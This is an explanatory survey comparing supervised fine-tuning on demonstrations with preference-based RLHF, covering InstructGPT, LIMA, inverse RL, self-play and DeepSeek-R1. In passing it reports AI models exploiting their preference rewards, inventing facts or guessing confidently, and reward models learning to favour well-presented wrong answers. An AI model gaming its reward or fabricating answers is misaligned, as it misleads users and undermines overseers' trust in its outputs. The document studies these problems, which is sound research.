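SFT measures a model's predictions against one person's exact words. Stiennon and colleagues objected that this treats important errors, such as making up a fact, the same as unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. Suppose a contractor wrote "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889". The model gave "opened" a probability of 5% because it favored "debuted", and gave "1889" a probability of 5% because it favored "1899". Each of the two tokens adds $-\ln 0.05$, or 3.0, to the loss, and the corrections are just as similar. If $z_k$ is the network's raw score for token $k$, and $p_k$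 is the probability that results from it, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the token the contractor wrote and 0 for all others. Training therefore pushes "debuted" down as hard as "1899". A rater who saw both versions would hardly notice the verb and would reject the wrong date. Lecture slides from Stanford repeat the objection and add that open-ended tasks have no single right answer to imitate.

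Over many demonstrations, though, differences in wording average out. If half of all writers say "opened" and half say "debuted", the loss is lowest when the model gives each word a probability of 50%. Careful writers don't date the tower to 1899, so that token's probability keeps falling. In a post on why chat models need reinforcement learning, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) considered the related complaint that SFT penalizes valid rewordings. Goldberg found it intuitive but unconvincing, because SFT works well in practice. SFT is still inefficient when data is limited, because part of the training goes toward matching word choices that don't matter.

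Stiennon and colleagues found some evidence that a summary's probability under a model is a poor guide to its quality. In pairs of summaries written by their 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, labelers preferred the one to which that model assigned higher probability only 54% of the time. The 6.7B reward model's scores matched the labelers' choices 70% of the time. On summaries from the policy trained with RLHF, the figures were 47% and 62%. Length explains part of this, since every extra token lowers a summary's total probability and labelers slightly preferred longer summaries. But the reward model was also sensitive to small changes in meaning. When labelers made minimal edits to improve a summary, it scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred the edited version 84% of the time.

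Imitation also copies bad examples. If a fifth of the writers leave out the main point, a perfect imitator leaves it out a fifth of the time. Developers can filter the demonstrations and have the model always write its most probable token, which suppresses rare habits. Stiennon and colleagues did both, dropping more than half of the candidate summaries, and their supervised model still lost to the one trained on comparisons. However, their filters tested for things like length and profanity, not directly for quality. Comparisons instead record which output people judged better. Lambert describes this preference data as a proxy for a loss function that nobody knows how to write down.

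### Recognizing what one cannot write

Most people can tell which of two eulogies is more moving, though few could write either. Training on demonstrations teaches a model to match the level of the people who wrote them. Training on comparisons can in principle take it past that level, because raters only have to recognize which answer is better. Stiennon and colleagues expected reward models to scale better to tasks where a good demonstration takes a lot of skill or time.

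A model could learn to write better answers than the people it imitates. Suppose it imitates a group of writers perfectly, so that the quality of its answers follows the same bell curve as theirs. If a flawless judge picks the best of four answers, the pick is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the writers' mean. That is better than about 85% of what the writers produce, and reinforcement learning can make such answers the norm. The actual gain per round of selection is smaller because real judges make mistakes. In both of OpenAI's early projects, two raters agreed only about 73% of the time.

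Selecting good answers doesn't require a reward model, however. A writer could draft four answers and submit the best. A developer could also have raters pick good answers, then use only those as demonstrations for SFT. Ouyang and colleagues mention imitating a subset of the comparison data as a simpler method worth exploring. If people do judge better than they write, which is disputed, that is a reason to pay them to judge, but it doesn't settle how to train on their judgments.

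### Learning from wrong answers

A comparison includes an answer that somebody rejected, while demonstrations contain only answers that somebody thought were good. Goldberg considers this difference part of the reason chat models need reinforcement learning. A careless or hostile teacher who shows only correct answers can mislead a learner by leaving out important cases. The teacher can no longer mislead the learner this way once the learner can propose its own answers and the teacher has to say truthfully whether they are right.

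The idea goes back to E. Mark Gold's 1967 work on learning a grammar from examples, which Dana Angluin developed in 1980. *A fast partial parse of natural language sentences using a connectionist method* reports that, for languages at least as complex as context-free ones, correct examples alone are strictly less powerful than correct and incorrect examples together. For instance, a learner who has heard "very good", "very very good" and "very very very good" can never tell from more correct examples of this kind whether the language has a limit on repetition that they haven't reached yet, but a single longer phrase marked incorrect would show that it does.

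Language models are in a somewhat different position, since their probabilities must add up to 1. Raising the probability of the demonstrated answer lowers the combined probability of all the others. This doesn't guarantee that SFT lowers the right ones, and the evidence suggests that it does so poorly. *Detecting and Exorcising Statistical Demons from Language Models* (2020) reports tests of small models trained only on good text. With more training, the models gave higher probability both to held-out good text and to text chosen as negative examples.

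Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, measured the value of wrong answers more directly. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B, an open model, on correct answers to grade-school science questions and a second copy on incorrect answers to the same questions. To take a multiple-choice test, the combined system picks the option with the highest value of

$$\log p_{+}(\text{answer}\mid\text{question}) - \log p_{-}(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})$$

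where $p_{+}$ comes from the first copy and $p_{-}$ from the second. All 6,615 correct answers together raised accuracy from 60% to 66%. Adding the wrong answers raised it to 81%. Most of the improvement came early, with nearly 15 percentage points between the 64th and the 128th wrong answer, while doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. The system did about as well when the first copy was simply the untrained base model.

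Wrong answers helped more when they were plausible. For "Which substance is a compound?", "salt water" was more useful than an answer to a different science question, though even unrelated text such as "is playing the piano" brought accuracy to about 70%. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge to answer correctly but spread its probability over plausible alternatives. This fits RLHF well, because a rejected answer that the policy wrote itself is usually close to a good one.

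The experiment is weaker evidence for *human* comparisons. The wrong answers came with the test, so no rater judged anything, and both copies learned by ordinary imitation. The second copy may also have learned the style test writers use for wrong options. And the combined system can't easily write text, so the experiment doesn't show how much learning from wrong answers improves a chatbot's replies.

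### Teaching a model to guess

The argument Goldberg finds most important comes from a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI. It applies to questions a model has to answer from memory, such as what commonly causes flu, but not to creative writing or tasks based on a text the user supplies.

Suppose a contractor answers such a question correctly. If the model learned the fact in pretraining, SFT teaches it to answer from what it learned. If it didn't, at best it memorizes one more fact. But developers want models to generalize, and this example generalizes to a habit of answering confidently without the relevant knowledge. Contractors can't avoid such examples because they don't know which facts the model has learned. In reinforcement learning, the model answers first and is then scored. Most made-up answers are wrong, so over time they score badly.

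Developers were then training small models on ChatGPT's answers. Goldberg concluded that a small model trained this way would learn to invent answers when ChatGPT's answers used facts the small model had not learned, and to decline questions it could have answered when ChatGPT declined them. *CS336 Lecture 15*, notes on a Stanford course about language models, lists a similar risk for demonstrations that contain citations. A model that was never trained on the cited paper may learn only that a good answer ends with something that looks like a reference.

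Later work supports the claim about SFT. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, found that training a model on new knowledge or unfamiliar text can encourage it to make things up. Demonstrations with more accurate content did not necessarily produce a more accurate model, as one would expect if the problem is unfamiliar facts rather than false ones. But they also found causes of hallucination in the reinforcement-learning step.

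Whether reinforcement learning discourages guessing depends on the reward. Goldberg suggests a high score for a correct answer, a fairly low one for "I don't know" and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. Set these at 1, 0 and $-c$. A model that is right with probability $p$ gains from guessing when

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 3$, guessing is better than admitting ignorance only above 75% confidence. With $c = 0$, guessing is always better. In RLHF nobody sets $c$ directly, so the reward model has to infer it from comparisons between confident wrong answers and admissions of ignorance. A rater who can't spot the error may well prefer the confident answer. Raters can also reward hedging too much. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they told raters to reward humility.

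InstructGPT's results are mixed. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the company's announcement of the models, includes these figures:

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to customers' prompts with made-up facts (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

In the first row, RLHF more than doubled the rate of invention compared with SFT alone. (Ouyang and colleagues put InstructGPT's rate at 21%.) Schulman's argument does not cover this result, because the rate counts made-up facts only in tasks such as summarization, where the answer should come from a supplied text. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions about the world, is closer to the intended case. InstructGPT did twice as well there, though Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic scoring overstated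 the gains from reinforcement learning. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, the largest SFT model was truthful 85% of the time and the largest InstructGPT model 61%. The SFT model managed this mostly by giving uninformative answers, but it could evidently still withhold an answer.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined, and in late 2026 it found a wide spread among leading models. Such models are commonly trained on human preference data, so the use of that data alone probably doesn't explain the spread. The reward given for declining seems a likelier cause, but the largest developers publish little about it. A model with a low rate may also decline questions that it would have answered correctly.

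SFT may also be able to fix this problem. Before writing the demonstrations, a developer can ask the model each question several times, then demonstrate "I don't know" for the questions it mostly gets wrong. Schulman's argument is therefore strong against demonstrations written without checking what the model knows, but weaker against demonstrations in general. It also supports using any reward that penalizes wrong answers, whether the reward comes from human comparisons or from another source, such as a program that checks facts.

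### Why raters compare instead of giving scores

Although a reward model is trained to score answers, asking raters for scores causes a problem because people use scales differently. Suppose a strict rater would give answer A 4 out of 7 and answer B 3, and a lenient rater would give them 6 and 5. Both think A is better, but if the strict rater grades only A and the lenient rater grades only B, B gets the higher score, 5 to 4. When each rater instead chooses between the two answers, whatever that rater adds to every score cancels out. The choice also stays the same if a rater uses only the middle of the scale.

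Comparisons also make it easier to notice when labelers' standards shift over time. Stiennon and colleagues worried that their labelers' criteria would drift over the months, so in most batches they included pairs comparing a summary from the supervised model with the Reddit user's own. They tracked how often labelers chose each, and the proportions stayed roughly constant.

These are good reasons, but neither OpenAI project tested them by training one model on scores and another on comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues defend their choice of comparisons in a footnote that cites a 2019 paper on evaluating dialogue. Both teams collected labels that combined features of scores and comparisons. Stiennon's labelers marked on a 9-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. InstructGPT's labelers graded each answer from 1 to 7 and then ranked the answers. They were encouraged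 to mark ties, which the team dropped before training the reward model. When Stiennon and colleagues evaluated summaries of news articles, the models' summaries differed so much in length that direct comparison was difficult, so they used 7-point scores instead.

Ouyang and colleagues did not think comparisons were necessarily the most efficient kind of feedback. They suggested that labelers could edit or critique a model's answers instead. An edit shows exactly which words were wrong, but when a labeler only chooses between two long answers, the reward model has to learn this from many other choices.

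### The founding experiments and their confounds

In the 2020 summarization project, labelers compared a model's summary of a Reddit post with the one the post's author had written. They preferred the model's summary 61% of the time when it came from a 1.3B model trained on comparisons, and 43% of the time when it came from a supervised model ten times larger. The 6.7B model trained on comparisons did better still. Its summaries scored 7 out of 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the Reddit users.

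Labelers preferred the comparison-trained models partly because they wrote longer summaries within the 48-token limit, which covered more. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues predicted labelers' choices from which model wrote each summary and the ratio of the summaries' lengths, then estimated the preference for summaries of equal length. This is in effect a Bradley-Terry model with an added term for length. Length explained about a third of the gap between the comparison-trained and demonstration-trained 6.7B models. After the correction, labelers still preferred the comparison-trained model's summaries to those written by Reddit users about 65% of the time.

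A more serious problem is that the supervised model imitated summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts, not to meet the standards that the labelers later applied. The comparison-trained model started from the same imitation and then also learned from the trained labelers' judgments. A fair test would have required paying those labelers to spend the same hours writing summaries. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that collecting those summaries would have been prohibitively expensive.

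Their news experiment shows how bad standard demonstrations can be. Labelers gave the reference summaries in a well-known dataset of news articles an average of 5.54 out of 7, and gave the first three sentences of each article 6.23. The researchers examined 20 cases in which the reference scored at least 3 points lower than those opening sentences. In 13 of them the reference omitted a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The references were highlights from news sites, often meant for readers who had already seen the headline. A model that imitates them learns to omit key points and add unsupported information, though comparisons are not the only way to fix this.

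InstructGPT removed this confound, since contractors wrote its demonstrations for the purpose. Labelers preferred its answers to those of the SFT baseline 73.4% of the time, and people who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. But the two models differed in more than the kind of feedback:

- The reward model learned from more than twice as many prompts as the SFT model, with several ranked answers to each instead of one written answer.
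- Only 11% of the SFT training prompts came from customers, against 80% for the reward model and all of those for reinforcement learning. The test prompts came from customers.
- The demonstrations were short. Half of those written for contractors' own prompts had 18 tokens or fewer, and half of those for customers' prompts had 39 or fewer.
- For the largest model, reinforcement learning took about 12 times as much computation as SFT.

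A baseline trained mainly on very short answers to contractors' prompts was probably easier to beat than one trained on full answers to customers' prompts.

The same evaluation shows how much the choice of demonstrations matters. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. These models won 29.8% and 26.8% of the time against the SFT baseline, which was trained on 13,000 prompts. In Bradley-Terry terms, switching from public datasets to purpose-written demonstrations raised the score by 0.9 to 1.0, and adding comparisons and reinforcement learning raised it by another 1.0.

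### What the same budget buys

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, came closer to running the test that OpenAI could not afford. They set totals of 100 to 20,000 training examples and divided each total between demonstrations and comparisons in five proportions. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters with SFT followed by DPO, in more than 1,000 runs covering summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school math.

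With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With more, a mixture worked best, often one made up mostly of comparisons. On three of the four tasks, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as training on 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations. In math, however, even the best mixture was only modestly better than demonstrations alone, and comparisons alone did poorly.

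Counting examples ignores any difference in price between demonstrations and comparisons. When Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o produce their math data, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a comparison $0.0011. For human work, they cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison. They also simulated other prices for a demonstration, from one-fifth to ten times the price of a comparison. Spending mainly on demonstrations worked better only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons.

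Such prices can only be for quick work. The comparisons in the summarization project took thousands of labeler hours, at roughly two minutes or more each. Writing a summary of at most 48 tokens might not take much longer, because the labeler has to read the post either way. Comparing should save more time for a long report or a difficult proof, provided that a rater can judge it without redoing the work.

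Equal numbers of comparisons and demonstrations also don't contain equal amounts of information, because each comparison includes two complete answers, and the chosen one may be better than anything in the demonstrations. This matters most for summarization, where Raghavendra and colleagues again took the demonstrations from Reddit users and the comparisons from OpenAI's dataset. For instruction following, both kinds of data came from the same source, and a mixture still performed best at larger budgets.

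They also repeated the main experiment with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a training method that needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer and no pairs. The results followed a similar pattern, so the benefit of preference data does not seem to depend on DPO's way of training on pairs. It could come from the rejected answers, as Goldberg's argument implies, or simply from the chosen answers being better. Running SFT on the chosen answers alone, with the same budget, would help separate these explanations.

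## The case for demonstrations, first or alone

Even developers who rely on comparisons almost always train on demonstrations first. Some researchers argue that demonstrations, used well, could make comparisons unnecessary.

### Why demonstrations come first

In reinforcement learning the policy writes the answers, so training can't reward an answer that the policy never gives. Goldberg, who argued that chat models need reinforcement learning to stop them from inventing facts, noted that a model that never says "I don't know" can't be rewarded for saying it. Goldberg suggested teaching the reply with some demonstrations and then continuing with reinforcement learning.

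Many developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in place of PPO. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. Suppose a model says "I don't know" once in 100,000 answers. With 16 answers per group, about one group in 6,000 contains that reply. If demonstrations raise the rate to 5%, more than half the groups contain it.

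Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how rare a behavior can be before reinforcement learning fails to learn it. They trained small models from scratch on records of a puzzle game in which a key usually opens a chest, but after two failures a hammer is more likely to work. When the records showed players switching to the hammer in 1 of 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts learned to switch. When the records showed it in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. Reinforcement learning even made the switch rarer, because it kept rewarding the key. The expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win predicted success, and about 35 such groups gave even odds. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at the 1-in-232 level. So reinforcement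 learning can find rare behavior with enough training, but using a few demonstrations is probably more efficient.

Comparisons have a similar limitation. A base model asked for the capital of France may respond with "What is the capital of Germany?" and "What is the capital of Spain?" A rater can pick one, but the choice gives no information about whether answering the question is better, because neither text answers it. If a base model answers the question 2% of the time, only about 4% of random pairs provide a useful contrast between an answer and a non-answer, compared with 50% for a model that answers half the time.

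The KL penalty also makes sense only if the starting model is worth staying close to. Suppose a good answer has 200 tokens, and the policy has to make each of them 1.5 times as probable as the starting model did. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty is $0.1 \times 200 \times \ln 1.5$, or 8.1. This is large, since a reward gap of 3 means that raters choose the better answer 95% of the time. SFT makes such answers probable beforehand, so the penalty applies only to further changes.

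Some of the best evidence for training on demonstrations first comes from math, where a program checks the answers. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, compared SFT followed by reinforcement learning with methods that mix the two throughout training. Llama-3.1-8B, which saw little math in pretraining, averaged 33.9 after SFT alone, 43.7 after SFT and then reinforcement learning, and 21.5 with the best mixed method. Reinforcement learning after SFT started at about 60% of the possible reward, while the mixed methods started near zero and one of them barely improved in 500 steps.

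Earlier papers had reported the opposite ranking. Limozin and colleagues traced much of the difference to two bugs in widely used training software, one of which discarded most of the data in each SFT update. Fixing both raised one SFT baseline from 48.3 to 54.0, so when imitation falls short in an experiment, the cause may be a bug in the training code.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything it could not already do. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites a count in which the trained model could solve a problem that its base model could not on only 0–1% of the problems in two math benchmarks, given up to 1,024 attempts each. But *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that with so many attempts, a model can guess a right answer by chance when there are few possible answers. One of the benchmarks, AIME, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999. If the count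 is roughly right, most new abilities must come from pretraining or demonstrations.

### A thousand good answers

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known claim that demonstrations are enough. They trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 demonstrations, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's as good or better 65% of the time against OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had been trained with RLHF, and 43% against GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that alignment only teaches it which format to use when responding to users.

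Those percentages include ties, and DaVinci003 started from a different pretrained model, so the study did not isolate the effect of RLHF. LIMA also relied on human judgments of answer quality. Its Stack Exchange answers had the most votes and a score of at least 10, and the researchers chose the final version of the model by hand because its loss on held-out text did not track the quality of its answers. LIMA had only 13 demonstrations of how to handle harmful requests. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

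Later work found that 1,000 general examples teach style much better than skill. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, 2024) trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's data and another on 1,000 worked solutions to grade-school math problems. On a math test, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the math copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two copies' answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time. As the number of math examples increased, formatting errors leveled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving.

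This is evidence against very small datasets, not against demonstrations, since the better copy had also learned only from demonstrations. If anything, it is a warning about comparisons, because a reward model trained on GPT-4o's choices would have learned to reward well-presented wrong answers. *LIMO* (2025) later extended the small-dataset claim to math, using carefully chosen examples of reasoning.

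Part of the dispute was over what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. In their version, the hypothesis holds if access to a pretrained model makes that program much shorter. They found programs of 151 kilobytes that adapted a pretrained model to perform strongly on some tasks. But getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained took programs of megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training cut this length by orders of magnitude. Both sides were therefore partly right. The measure doesn't show whether demonstrations or comparisons are the better source of the information needed to adapt a model.

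### When a model continues its own text

LIMA's method has a weakness that better data alone may not remove. During SFT, the model predicts the next token of text that somebody else wrote, but in use it continues its own text. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*. If the model chooses one odd token, the text becomes unlike anything in its training data, and the model is then more likely to choose another.

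Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance of a bad token when the text so far is good, and $T$ the length of the answer. If mistakes had no effect on later tokens, the expected number of bad tokens would be $\varepsilon T$. In the worst case, every token after the first bad one is also bad, and the expected number is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right] \approx \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

where the approximation holds while $\varepsilon T$ is small. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 500$, there is half a bad token on average if mistakes don't spread, and about 107 if they always do. Language models usually stay far from the worst case, because they can recover from an odd phrase. But they sometimes fall into loops, in which each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable.

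RLHF reduces exposure bias because the policy trains on answers that it wrote. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest that RLHF outperforms SFT partly for this reason and partly because the reward model can generalize. The reduction in exposure bias depends on who writes the text, not on where the reward comes from. DPO on a fixed set of answers from other models uses comparisons but never trains the policy on its own text. With a reward learned from demonstrations, the policy can train on its own text without any comparisons.

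### Rewards inferred from demonstrations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from examples of good behavior and looks for a reward that would explain them. Zeng and colleagues look for the reward whose best policy makes the demonstrations as probable as possible. With $\beta$ set to 1, the logarithm of the best policy is $\log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x) + r_\phi(x,y) - \log Z(x)$. Differentiating its average over the demonstrations with respect to the reward model's parameters $\phi$ gives

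$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \text{demonstrations}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big]$$

Training therefore raises the scores of the demonstrations and lowers the scores of the policy's own answers, until the reward model can no longer distinguish them. In practice, the team used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, with the demonstration as the winner and the policy's answer as the loser. They then trained the policy on the resulting reward, collected new answers and repeated the process. If the policy falls into a loop, the next reward model learns to give loops low scores.

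They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using 10,000 demonstrations written by a larger model. GPT-4o chose the small model's summaries over the larger model's 24% of the time after SFT and 33% after inverse reinforcement learning. The learned reward also came to match more of the human comparisons that were not used to train it.

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) used a much simpler reward, a classifier that separates demonstrations from the policy's answers by eight features such as length, topic and helpfulness. They trained a small Qwen model on 4,000 demonstrations and had another model compare its answers with the original model's. The model trained with SFT won 79.0% of these comparisons, and the one trained with SFT and then the inferred reward won 85.8%. Training on the inferred reward without SFT first won only 72.1%, so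 starting with SFT matters here too. With just 500 demonstrations, though, training on the inferred reward did better than SFT (64.6% to 57.9%), even without SFT first.

These are real gains from data that SFT had already used. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) gives further reasons to want such methods: preference labels are noisy and expensive, and sharing data with annotators can compromise privacy. But few of the demonstrations came from people. The summaries came from a model trained with RLHF, Wiliński's team used answers from GPT-5.1, and *Inverse-RLignment* (2024), an earlier attempt, used GPT-4. The helpfulness feature was a score from another language model. The experiments show that a developer can pass on the benefit of comparisons through demonstrations, but not that anyone could have done without comparisons in the first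 place.

### Self-play against demonstrations

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), introduced in 2024, gets a similar effect without a separate reward model. It uses the DPO loss, with the demonstration as the chosen answer and an answer from the model's previous version as the rejected one. That previous version also replaces the SFT model in the formula.

After each round, the new model writes the next set of rejected answers. Once its answers have the same distribution as the demonstrations, the pushes up and down cancel on average and learning stops. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, show that SPIN is a form of imitation in this sense, so the demonstrations limit how good the model can get. They also point out that SPIN treats the model's answer as the loser even when it is as good as the demonstration or better, as it sometimes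 is. A rater could have chosen the model's answer, but SPIN labels each pair without anyone comparing the two answers.

SPIN's results are uneven. When Zeng and colleagues ran it on a 7-billion-parameter chat model, the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, rose from 5.37 to 6.16 after one round and fell to 3.29 after two. Their method reached 6.60 after two rounds. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) attributes SPIN's instability to the structure of its objective. On the narrower task of writing spreadsheet formulas, *FormulaSPIN* (2026) reports a rise from 63.4% to 69.1% exact matches over four rounds and almost no change after that.

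### Imitating the best of several answers

A model can outperform its demonstrators if its own best answers become the demonstrations. In *rejection sampling*, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a filter discards the bad ones, and SFT trains the model on the rest. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, 16 attempts have a 97% chance of including at least one correct solution. Training on correct solutions then makes them more common.

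DeepSeek used this method for R1. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the company kept 600,000 correct reasoning samples from a model partway through training and added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing. It then went back to the base model and ran SFT on the combined set.

The training step is pure imitation, but the method still needs a way to judge answers. Where no program can check them, comparisons are again needed to select the data. In *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) even describe RLHF as imitation of the answers raters chose.

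### Training without demonstrations

DeepSeek also tried the opposite approach, skipping demonstrations. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with rewards based on fixed rules that checked the final answer and the format. The company suspected that demonstrations would hold the model back, because people who write out solutions often omit the steps where they check or reconsider their work. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult high-school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the model began to check and revise its own reasoning.

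R1-Zero's success is strong evidence that a capable base model can learn to reason without an SFT stage, but weaker evidence that it can do so without any examples. The base model was trained on a great deal of mathematical and programming text, and *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero also used no human comparisons, so its success is not evidence that they work better than demonstrations.

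R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. It was also weak at writing and at answering general questions. To fix this, DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model with demonstrations restored. The first set included R1-Zero outputs that people had filtered and corrected, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025). The company tested R1 after each stage:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after first SFT | after reasoning RL | after second SFT | after final RL |
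|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following explicit instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Open-ended requests, judged by a model (ArenaHard) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| Competition math (AIME 2024) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |

Training on a few thousand demonstrations put R1 25 points ahead of R1-Zero at following instructions but 19 points behind in math. DeepSeek attributes the math deficit to the small number of demonstrations, and later stages closed it. R1's scores on open-ended requests jumped in the final stage, which added reward models trained on preferences. The jump probably overstates the value of preferences, because DeepSeek-V3 had judged the training pairs using the prompt format of ArenaHard, a benchmark for such requests. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it found that longer training with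 them encouraged the model to exploit them.

By 2026, starting with demonstrations was standard again. Verma finds the same order in R1 and in Alibaba's Qwen3, and notes that the strongest open models repeat the sequence, using each stage to produce data for the next. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) calls SFT followed by reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation "the standard paradigm". In on-policy distillation, a model writes its own answers and learns to match a teacher model's token probabilities on them, so it imitates the teacher without exposure bias. For *DeepSeek-V4*, the company trained specialist models with SFT and then reinforcement learning, and used distillation instead of its previous model's mixed reinforcement-learning stage.

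Developers still disagree about how much the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations, contributes. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) reports that demonstrations did not raise a search agent's final score, but that training sometimes collapsed into garbled output without them. *ExpRL* (2026) found that SFT made a model less likely to verify its own reasoning, much as DeepSeek had feared, and proposes a different way to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. The developers of *Rufus-Air* write that SFT is "not merely a warm-up". They used 27 billion tokens of answers for SFT, and RLHF was the last of their eight stages.

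## Whether judging an answer is easier than writing one

Supporters of comparisons often say that judging is easier than writing. They may mean that people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, in which case developers should pay people to judge. Or they may mean that a neural network needs less data to learn to judge answers than to write them, in which case developers should train a reward model on whatever data they have. Either can be true without the other. For example, raters who always pick the longer of two legal memos judge badly, but a network can learn to predict their choices from very few examples.

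### How well people judge long or expert answers

For some tasks, checking an answer is clearly easier than finding one. An example is finding a Hamiltonian cycle, which on a map of towns and roads is a route that visits every town once and returns to the start. Anyone can check a proposed route by following it on the map, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds such a route on every large map. Researchers call this difference a *generation-verification gap*.

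Most requests to a chat model have no such check. To confirm that a summary of a company's accounts leaves out nothing important, a rater has to read the accounts. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts reviewed AI answers to questions about scholarly papers. They found some failures hard to diagnose without prompting, because they had to compare the answers with the source documents. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) often skimmed or matched keywords instead of checking the reasoning. They struggled to detect contradictions and subtle biases, and fluent answers made them more willing to fill in gaps themselves.

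Expertise is not always enough to judge an answer well. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) includes a set of medical questions with flawed solutions. Almost all the language models tested did better than a single human expert, both at judging the solutions and at identifying the errors. A panel might have done better than one expert, since several clinicians worked together to produce the correct labels.

A clear standard helps people judge answers consistently. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), two people who graded the same human-written math solutions with the same rubric gave identical scores 82% of the time and never disagreed severely, whereas no model judge matched the expert score more than 38% of the time. But a rater choosing between two replies to an unfamiliar prompt usually has no rubric that detailed.

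None of these studies had the same people write answers too, so they don't measure the difference between judging and writing. A doctor who overlooks an error in someone else's diagnosis might have made the same error. The studies do show that raters miss errors, and a reward model is trained on the resulting judgments. Suppose raters compare a correct answer with a flawed one, and 30% of them notice the flaw. If the rest choose at random, the correct answer wins 65% of the time and the reward model learns to score it higher. If the rest choose the flawed answer 75% of the time because it reads better, the correct answer wins only 47.5% of the time, and the reward model learns to score the flawed answer higher.

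People probably find it easier to judge an answer than to write one when they can check it quickly or when the difference between answers is visible on the page, as with tone or clarity. The advantage may be small when they would have to redo the work to find the error.

### Why a reward model should add nothing

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of whether networks learn to judge answers more easily than to write them. It examines why *online* preference training works better than *offline* training in most experiments, despite being more complicated. Offline training, such as DPO, trains the policy directly on comparisons. Online training, such as RLHF, uses the comparisons to train a reward model, which then scores new answers that the policy writes.

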